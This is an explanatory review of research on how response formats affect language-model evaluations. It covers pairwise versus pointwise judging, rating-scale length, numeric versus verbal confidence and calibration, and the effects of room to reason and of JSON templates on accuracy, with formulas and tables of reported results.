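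Comparison does not always lead to better selection either. In a stricter test, with four candidates per prompt and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each candidate individually for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5, although the GPT-5 test was only a pilot.

A finer distinction can also rest on irrelevant features of style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features mislead judges more in one format than in the other, using four open-weight models as judges. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. The judge switched its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of comparisons based on separate scores.

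Coarse scores would make style appear to have more weight in a comparison even if its weight were the same in both formats. For example, if a judge's internal assessment of a response is 5.1 on a seven-point scale and an assertive tone raises it to 5.4, both versions get a score of 5, but a direct comparison favours the assertive one. In a separate test with responses of equal quality, the scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases and the comparisons in only 2% to 7%, so rounding could have hidden many small differences in the scores.

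Another of their experiments is harder to explain by rounding. Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to assess only whether a response followed three formatting instructions. They paired a response that followed all three with one that broke one, two or three. The judges generally identified the better response, whether they scored the responses or compared them directly. The researchers then made the worse response more assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when that response broke only one or two instructions, but the scores remained about as accurate as before.

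Here the scores still put the better response first, so the two formats must have ranked many of the same pairs in opposite orders. Rounding can create ties but can't reverse an order, so the judge more likely weighted or combined the evidence differently in each format. But the cause may be the presence of a second response in the prompt rather than having to choose, since an assertive reply stands out more next to a plain one.

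*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that a model judge is more biased by length and tone when it compares two responses, but easier to fool with responses designed to exploit it when it scores them one at a time.

### When the model sees all the options

If the prompt shows all the items whether the model is scoring or comparing, comparison no longer has the advantage of a reference point. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) used this setup in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, with 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Five models, now old, picked one option, ranked all of them or gave each a numerical score. The researchers measured how often the picked, top-ranked or highest-scoring option was correct.

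| Model | Picked one | Ranked all | Scored all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.3% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 78.0% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 76.5% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 62.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 83.7% | 82.7% |

Ranking and scoring never differed by more than two points. Both differed more from picking a single option, and GPT-4o did better with either of them. In this test, having to address every option mattered more than whether the answer was a set of scores or a ranking. Formats with similar totals can still produce different answers to individual questions, and questions with a correct answer leave less room to weigh evidence differently than questions of taste do.

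Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied models' preferences between cover letters, which are a matter of taste. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either rated how strongly they preferred one letter to the other or gave each letter its own rating on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues converted both kinds of rating to a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no preference.

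The two methods differed significantly at the 1% level on three of the six dimensions. The largest effect was 0.168, for indulgence versus restraint, and the smallest was 0.025. As written, the formula for these effects halves the difference between the averages when both groups are the same size, so the actual gaps may be twice as large. The comparisons were also more spread out than the separate ratings, which clustered around no preference.

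This pattern resembles the model judges' ties. When two letters both score a 4, their scores show no preference, even if the model would slightly favour one in a comparison. The design also can't show whether relative weights change, because the two letters in a pair were meant to differ only in tone, so the model never had to weigh tone against something else, such as experience.

### How many points should a scale have?

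Khan and colleagues also varied the length of the scale, using four, five or six points. They rescaled all the ratings to 0–1 and calculated the standard deviation of the three scales' average ratings, which ranged from 0.031 to 0.088. The effect of scale length was significant at the 1% level on four of the six dimensions. Ratings tended to be more concentrated on the four-point scale and more dispersed or extreme on the six-point scale.

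Rounding alone could produce effects of this size. A neutral rating on a five-point scale is 0.5 after rescaling, but four-point and six-point scales have no midpoint. If a neutral model always picks the option just above the middle, its ratings become 0.67 on the four-point scale and 0.60 on the six-point scale. The standard deviation of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.60 is about 0.07, even though the model is neutral about the letters each time. On five of the six dimensions, asking for reasons before the rating had a larger effect than the choice between comparison and separate ratings.

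A scale without a neutral option can also make indifference look like a preference. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, it chose the neutral option every time on a five-point scale but favoured some countries on a four-point scale. The forced answers may reflect a weak tendency in the model, but we can learn little from them about its strength.

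Models don't necessarily use all the points on a scale. As a judge, GPT-5 used about a fifth of the values available to it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that 27% of human answers were at the extremes of the scale, compared with 2.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's. All the models tested used the midpoint at least as often as people did.

Such clustering can also come from a lack of information. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had a model predict older Europeans' answers to survey questions, with the permitted answers listed in the prompt. In one example, the options were multiples of ten from 0 to 100. When the prompt included only a few demographic facts about the person, the predictions clustered around the population average. They varied more when it included about 175 of the person's other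 survey answers. The options were the same in both cases, so at least some of the clustering came from missing information. An evaluator who sees a narrow range of scores should therefore check what information the model was given before blaming the scale.

### Ratings and choices about money

The nearest thing to the human research on bets is an experiment by Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and also had them choose between sure amounts and gambles. The answers are ratings that a model produces on request, not evidence that it feels anything. The researchers described the ratings with a power function:

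$$r = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where *x* is the amount and *r* is the strength of the rating. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. When nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was never above 0.37. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts under other conditions. Their values were about 0.2 in separate prompts, 0.34 to 0.56 when they could see their earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the amounts together. Doubling the amount thus raised the rating by about 15% in the first case and by up to 97% in the last.

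The response scale was the same throughout, so asking for a number can't explain this change. The models apparently spread their answers over the scale only when the prompt included other amounts or ratings. On a curve of this kind, larger gains still get higher ratings than smaller ones, so it is not evidence that a model ordered the amounts differently.

The gap between gains and losses looks more like a change in weights. In separate prompts, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 close to +50, but losses of the same size only about −25. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses overall. This imbalance largely disappeared when the models made choices. Marks and Vollberg estimated how much a loss counted in those choices relative to an equal gain, where 1 means equal weight. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, compared with about 2 in studies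 of human choice.

Even so, a model could produce both results without changing how it weighs gains and losses. It might value a £10 gain and a £10 loss as equal and opposite, but use more of the scale above zero than below it. Every gain would still rank above every loss, and the imbalance would arise only when the model turned the value into a rating. When the two models rated all the amounts together, one showed no significant imbalance and the other rated losses slightly more strongly. The models' own ratings also did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did, whether because of weighting or output mapping.

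### How to measure the weights

To find out whether a score and a comparison weigh evidence differently, researchers need options that differ in at least two attributes, as the companies did. They would then estimate the weights separately in each format. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) shows how to do half of this. It estimates the weights behind models' choices with a multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing option *i* is

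$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

With only two attributes, a price and a view, the value of an option would be

$$V_i = \beta_{\text{price}}\,\text{price}_i + \beta_{\text{view}}\,\text{view}_i$$

The view is worth −β<sub>view</sub> / β<sub>price</sub> dollars to the model. If the view adds 1 to the value and each dollar of price subtracts 0.05, it is worth $20.

This ratio is useful because it stays the same when both coefficients shrink or grow by the same factor. A model that responds more cautiously in one format may have both coefficients halved, but the view is still worth $20. If the view were worth $20 in choices and $40 in ratings of the same options, a uniformly compressed scale could not explain the difference. To rule out uneven use of the scale too, researchers would have to allow for any order-preserving conversion of value into a rating. They would also need to vary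 the attributes independently, as Mellers and colleagues did, to tell a change in the weights from a change in how the model combines the attributes.

Any difference between formats would also have to be larger than the effect of wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found that paraphrasing the prompt produced a wide spread in the amounts that models appeared willing to pay, and that the order of the options strongly influenced some smaller models. Researchers would therefore need to test several paraphrases of the prompt in each format, and both orders of the options, before concluding that the format changed how a model weighs evidence.

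## Do a percentage and a verbal hedge report the same confidence?

A percentage and a verbal hedge usually don't report the same confidence, at least in the models researchers have tested. When a model rates its confidence in the same answers once as a percentage and once in words, the answers it rates safest in one format only loosely match those it rates safest in the other. Some of the mismatch comes from translating between words and numbers, particularly in small models. But both ratings seem to draw on much of the same source, and both are also affected by things other than the evidence for the answer, such as whether the model appears to have written it.

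An evaluator can check a model's confidence in an answer against whether the answer is right, which isn't possible with a rating of a cover letter or a bet.

### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". An evaluator can ask the model how likely this answer is to be correct, and it might say 85%. If the evaluator instead gives it a list of phrases to choose from, it might pick a verbal hedge such as "very likely". Evaluators usually have to convert the hedge to a number before they can analyse it.

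Researchers can also measure confidence by the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This works best when the answer is a single option letter or digit, because in free text the probability is split among several wordings of the same answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true and record the probability of the token "True".

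Token probabilities are often too extreme in instruction-tuned models, so evaluators soften them. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used the formula

$$c = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell / T)_{\hat{y}}$$

where ℓ contains the log-probabilities of the options, ŷ is the option the model chose, and *T* is a constant fitted on separate questions. If the chosen option leads its only rival by 4 in log-probability, its raw probability is 0.98. With *T* = 4 it becomes 0.73. The fitted values of *T* ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

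Finally, the evaluator can ask the same question ten times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. Eight answers of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney" give a confidence of 0.8 in "Canberra". This takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer. Because it measures consistency, a model that has learned a false answer may repeat it ten times and get a confidence of 1.0.

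### Calibrated on average, different on each question

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers. Of all the answers that a calibrated model rates at 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* with the share of correct answers:

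$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Two formats can both have an ECE of zero and still disagree about individual questions. Here is an invented example with 40 questions in four groups of ten:

| Group | Correct answers | Stated number | Hedge, converted to a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 80% | 40% |
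| C | 6 of 10 | 40% | 80% |
| D | 2 of 10 | 40% | 40% |

The model states 80% for groups A and B, where it gets 16 of 20 answers right, and 40% for C and D, where it gets 8 of 20 right. Its verbal hedges correspond to 80% for A and C, where it also gets 16 of 20 right, and 40% for B and D, where it gets 8 of 20 right. Both formats are perfectly calibrated, but they differ by 40 points on half of the questions, and the correlation between them is zero. Someone who acts only on answers rated at 80% would act on groups A and B if given percentages, but on A and C if given hedges.

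On Kumaran's multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 when it gave its confidence as a number and 0.24 when it used verbal labels. The correlation between its numeric and verbal confidence was only 0.51.

A calibrated confidence can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that gets half of its answers right and always reports 50% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

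### How closely the formats agree

The two formats agreed very little in a preregistered test by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), who fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports tests of five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. The models rated their confidence both from 0 to 100 and with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two formats rank the answers, was 0.126, below the 0.60 required to pass.

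In a third format, the model could answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

so a model should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.7 points. Yet among the answers that the models rated at 90 or higher, they passed on 26.8%. The correlation with passing and answering was 0.247 for the labels and slightly negative for the numbers. Either the numbers did not express whatever determined the choice, or these small models failed to apply the scoring rule.

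Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the labels. The correlation of 0.126 may therefore be low because the numbers contained almost no information, rather than because the model drew on different evidence for the numbers than for the labels.

The two formats usually agree more closely in larger models, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect. Kumaran compared a 0–100 scale with ten verbal labels in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without written reasoning. The correlations between the two formats ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA and from 0.03 to 0.46 on MMLU-Pro. One of the lowest, 0.09, again came from a lack of variation, because Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses.

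Kumaran's design rules out two simple explanations for the rest of the disagreement. The prompt included a numerical range beside each label, such as 0.8–0.9 for "Highly likely", so the models didn't have to guess what the labels meant. The models also always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't have produced the differences.

Researchers need to compare several number prompts to find out whether the disagreement is specific to words. Xia and colleagues wrote seven prompts. Some changed the numerical range (0–1, 0–100% or 0–10) or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two offered 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as a plain list or as lettered options. The number prompts tended to agree more with each other than with the phrase prompts. Larger models were more consistent across all seven. Models with up to 32 billion parameters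 had particular trouble with the lettered list.

A model's confidence in the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.087 across the seven prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording only the request for the answer produced a standard deviation of 0.014. Part of the larger figure may come from the conversion table, which turned "Likely" into 0.70 and "Almost Certain" into 0.95 regardless of the model's actual confidence.

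### From a number to a word and back

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how models translate between numbers and verbal hedges, without asking a factual question. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described this probability. In a separate prompt, they asked what number the phrase stood for. If 30 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 20, the round-trip error is 10. They ran 150 round trips with each of 19 models.

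Two reference points help to interpret the errors. A model that always returns 50, whatever the number is, has an expected error of 25. A model with a limited vocabulary makes some error even if it is perfectly consistent. If it uses *k* evenly spaced values, each covers an interval of width 100/*k*. A random number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle of its interval, so the lowest possible average error is 25/*k*.

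| Model | Distinct values returned (*k*) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The size of the vocabulary explains little of the error in the weaker models, which can be inconsistent when turning numbers into phrases or phrases back into numbers. Gemma 4 8B used almost three different phrases, on average, in five attempts at the same number. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases fairly consistently but converted them back to numbers badly. When Petridis and colleagues asked it to explain its number for "impossible", it sometimes answered 50%, for lack of context, and at least once gave 90%, apparently because it had reversed the scale.

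The models' use of individual words also differs from people's. Petridis and colleagues compared the numbers that models gave 11 expressions with averages from 20 earlier studies of human readers. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did.

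A verbal hedge can mislead a reader even if the model's estimate is accurate. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance of side effects and the patient takes it to mean 15%. The patient will feel safer than the estimate justifies. If the model calls recovery unlikely, the same mismatch makes the patient too pessimistic. The mismatch also occurs with positive words such as "likely", and there is only weak evidence that it is larger for negative words.

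Inconsistent translation between words and numbers can explain why the two rank a model's answers differently, but an upward shift that keeps the words in order can't. Inconsistent translation could account for much of the disagreement in small models. It is a less obvious explanation for GPT-4o, whose round-trip error averaged only 7 points over the whole scale. However, models tend to give confidence ratings near the top of the scale, and if most ratings are between 90 and 100, an error of 7 points is enough to change their order.

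### Commitment and correctness

If stated confidence estimates the chance of being right, it should be good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran tested whether it is better at predicting a model's later choice between giving its answer to a user and abstaining. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Only a later prompt mentioned the choice and required the model to make it.

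Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and format, the AUC was 0.16 higher on average for the choice, and Kumaran found no significant difference between verbal labels and numbers. Token probabilities showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for labels and 0.50 to 0.68 for numbers. They did not have this advantage in models that reason before they answer, where labels did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

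The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it abstains. That confidence predicts correctness less well, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong 30% of the time.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, with a median AUC of 0.64, but not whether its answer was correct, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit to the answer, but it could also be an error that affects both the rating and the later choice. Either way, this part of the rating doesn't help a user judge whether the answer is right.

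This readiness seems to exist before anyone asks about confidence. In Gemma 4, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. The text up to that point contained no request for a rating, so verbal ratings and percentages could both draw on the same state. Kumaran then took the direction in the hidden states that distinguished high from low verbal confidence and removed its overlap with the corresponding direction for token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often.

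### The model's own answer

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models to rate their confidence in each of the four options for MMLU questions. They presented the options one at a time, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The evidence for an option was the same in both cases, but the wording of the request changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer".

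Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence in every format. The table gives the average increase in percentage points on four tests:

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Seven verbal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

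The labels moved more than the percentages on all four tests. This was also true for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where the labels moved by 22 points and the percentages by 11. However, the two formats often moved together. On MMLU, both rose by less than 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B, while for Qwen3 30B the percentages rose by 35 points and the labels by 46.

On MMLU, exactly one option is correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total ranged across formats from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating reduced the calibration error without further training, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing this.

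### Training a model to hedge consistently

A model can learn to match its hedges to how often its own answers agree. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on these hedged answers.

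Their measure of success compares how decisive an answer sounds, *D*, with the agreement behind it, *C*:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Eikema and colleagues average the score so that each level of agreement counts equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges. The more successful of two training versions raised the score to 0.78, with similar results on two tests not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across the tests and versions. The researchers report that the method also works when the model expresses its uncertainty in numbers.

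Neither format therefore prevents a model from expressing the same confidence in both. Because the training created the link, the result doesn't show that a model without that training has one. A score of 0.78 also leaves an average gap of 22 points between the hedge and the agreement. If a numerical version did equally well, the two formats could still differ by up to 44 points on average.

Agreement is a sensible target for this kind of training, as Ghosh and colleagues found when they compared it with hedges on 842 questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). It has three components:

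$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is how well the confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from the rest, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers. After the researchers calibrated both measures, the hedges had a lower ECE than agreement (0.037 vs. 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 vs. 0.064), so their Brier score was worse (0.171 vs. 0.147). The hedges were well calibrated mainly because they stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%.

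### One signal with different noise?

If a number and a hedge express the same underlying confidence with different random errors, the correlation between them should depend only on how noisy each format is. In the standard formula,

$$r_{nw} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{nn}\,r_{ww}}$$

Here, *r<sub>nw</sub>* is the correlation between numbers and words, *r<sub>nn</sub>* is the correlation between two versions of the number prompt, and *r<sub>ww</sub>* is the correlation between two versions of the word prompt. If both formats express the same signal, ρ is 1. For example, if *r<sub>nn</sub>* and *r<sub>ww</sub>* are both 0.8, a single signal would give an *r<sub>nw</sub>* of 0.8, whereas an *r<sub>nw</sub>* of 0.4 would imply that ρ is 0.5.

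By this reasoning, the higher agreement among Xia and colleagues' number prompts could mean either that words express something different or that they are noisier. Smaller models had trouble with the lettered list, which suggests noise, since it offered the same phrases as the plain list.

A correlation ρ well below 1 would not prove that the model draws on different evidence about the answer, because the way it converts confidence into each format could lower ρ on its own. For example, a model might report every confidence above a certain level as 100 but still distinguish "very likely" from "almost certain".

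Ownership affects verbal hedges more than percentages. This is the best hint that a model weighs something differently in the two formats, but it would also happen if the model simply used more of the verbal scale. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the effect of ownership with the effect of the answer being correct. Suppose ownership adds 18 points to a percentage and correctness adds 36, while the figures for words are 27 and 54. Ownership then counts half as much as correctness in both formats, and only the use of the scale differs.

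For now, it seems more likely that percentages and hedges draw on the same source and differ in output mapping and noise. Both predict commitment better than correctness, and both express more confidence when the answer appears to be the model's own. There is stronger evidence that stated confidence and token probabilities differ in content. When Kumaran removed the part of the token probabilities that the verbal labels could predict, the rest still separated right answers from wrong ones, with a median AUC of 0.69. So at least in models that answer without reasoning, token probabilities contain information about correctness that the verbal labels leave out.

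## How much depends on room to write before answering?

Room to write matters most when a task takes several steps. Without it, one model's mathematics score fell by two thirds, and some models lost about 15 percentage points on trivia questions. But when the prompt contains all the facts and the model only has to weigh them, writing a rationale first can make its judgement worse. Many current models reason before their visible reply, so a format that allows only an answer doesn't always stop them from working through the problem first.

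### What writing adds

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Suppose a user asks which river flows through the city where Mozart was born. If the format allows only the name of the river, the model has to work out that the city is Salzburg and that its river is the Salzach before it writes anything. If it can write before answering, it can start with "Mozart was born in Salzburg". "Salzburg" is then part of the input, and the model only has to recall which river flows through it.

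With reasoning, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* depends on every text *r* that the model might write first:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

A written step helps only if the model usually gets that step right. Suppose the model writes "Salzburg" 90% of the time and then names the right river in 95% of those cases. The other 10% of the time, it writes "Vienna" and wrongly answers "the Danube". Overall, it is right about 86% of the time. If it wrote "Salzburg" only half the time, it would be right about 48% of the time, which could be worse than answering immediately.

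In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced models to leave their thinking block empty. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 80.9% to 25.9%. Olmo 3 7B's score fell only from 85.8% to 71.6%, perhaps because it did some of its working in the visible reply.

### Recalling a simple fact

Writing before answering also helps with questions that have no intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", though the reason is less obvious. Ma and Hewitt found that on trivia questions from TriviaQA, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo 3 7B's from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only one point. The gains were smaller on questions from real Google searches, at 6 points or less.

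An empty thinking block may be unfamiliar to a model, which could explain some of the loss. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models with a built-in switch for reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. This reveals correct answers that a model rarely gives, since a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this rate for all three models on both tests, and its advantage often grew with more attempts.

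To test how much of the gain from reasoning came from its content, one experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. In a separate analysis, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text seems to have produced most of the single-attempt gain. Writing the phrase only once worked less well, so the additional tokens themselves helped, presumably by giving the model more computation. On SimpleQA Verified, however, accuracy declined when the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

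Over many attempts, filler never matched real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues therefore extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked much better than filler of similar length. For example, without reasoning, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal only when the prompt listed the first nine.

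Incorrectly recalled facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this gap is probably because hard questions produce both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

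Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, and it might also let the model work out a fact it never learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models didn't know without it, but only 5% to 20% of the unknown facts they hadn't stored. The models' answers also became more consistent, so the gains weren't just lucky hits from more varied guesses. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order in which the passage mentioned two things.

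In these experiments, the format changes what a model retrieves. The prompt contains no options or hints, and the model produces a fact that it otherwise could not.

### Does JSON make a model reason worse?

Programs often need a reply in a fixed template such as JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that such templates harmed reasoning, and that stricter ones did more harm. A critic named Kurt then challenged this conclusion with experiments on the same datasets, according to *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025). Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the 2025 paper's own analysis found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

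Part of the disagreement comes from treating "JSON" as a single condition. A JSON template with only an answer field leaves no room for reasoning. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Fan found that GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 17.0% with an answer-only template. Adding a reasoning field raised the score to 58.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost nothing with the answer-only template, perhaps because they wrote their working outside the template.

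A template can lower accuracy even when it allows reasoning. Fan tested a long one with fields for restating the problem, listing known values and checking each step. As a control, models had to cover the same points in ordinary prose.

| Required reply | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Prose covering the same points as the template | 80.7% | 53.7% |
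| Long JSON template | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Long JSON template, four times the token limit | 84.0% | 36% |

Haiku lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of space, hitting the original limit of 2,048 tokens in 49% of its JSON replies. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, so its loss must have another cause. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with the mathematics. The template may also have led GPT-4o mini to write out less of its working, since its JSON replies were only slightly longer than its free ones (852 tokens to 752) even though they had to fill the extra fields. When the model reasoned freely first and filled in the template afterwards, it recovered 87% of the lost accuracy.

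Sonnet scored about 89% with or without the long template, which Fan takes as evidence that stronger models have spare capacity. But when Fan later repeated a test of the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's software. Sonnet's scores in the other formats didn't change, however, so the drop is still a format effect, and it makes the claim about stronger models less certain.

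Software can also enforce a template by blocking every token that would break it:

$$P_{\text{enforced}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on three reasoning tests. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a template, and 55.7% when software also enforced the template. The request therefore caused most of the loss. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

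These templates had a field for reasoning, but 71% of the templated replies were still shorter than the free ones. A correct answer was most likely to become wrong when the reply became much shorter or much longer. Enforcing a template occasionally removed the reasoning altogether. With an enforced XML template, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics and sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

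### Right answers that the scorer misses

Some of the measured losses come from scoring errors. Lee and colleagues first marked the mathematics answers with a fixed program and found that templates lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points. When a model judge compared each reply with the reference answer instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss in reasoning came from the scorer. The program had rejected answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the reference was "3,5,7".

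Free text can cause the same problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models reply in a fixed form such as "Answer: C", reply freely, or reason first, and then extracted the chosen letter with either text-matching rules or a model trained for the job.

| Required reply | Accuracy with rules | No answer found by rules | Accuracy with trained extractor |
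|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Free | 57.8% | 5.5% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning first | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |

With rule-based answer extraction, reasoning seemed to make no difference. With the trained extractor, reasoning showed a benefit of 2.3 points overall and 3.6 points in science and mathematics, but none in the humanities. Letting a model reason freely can make it more accurate than requiring a fixed form, but its answers are harder to mark.

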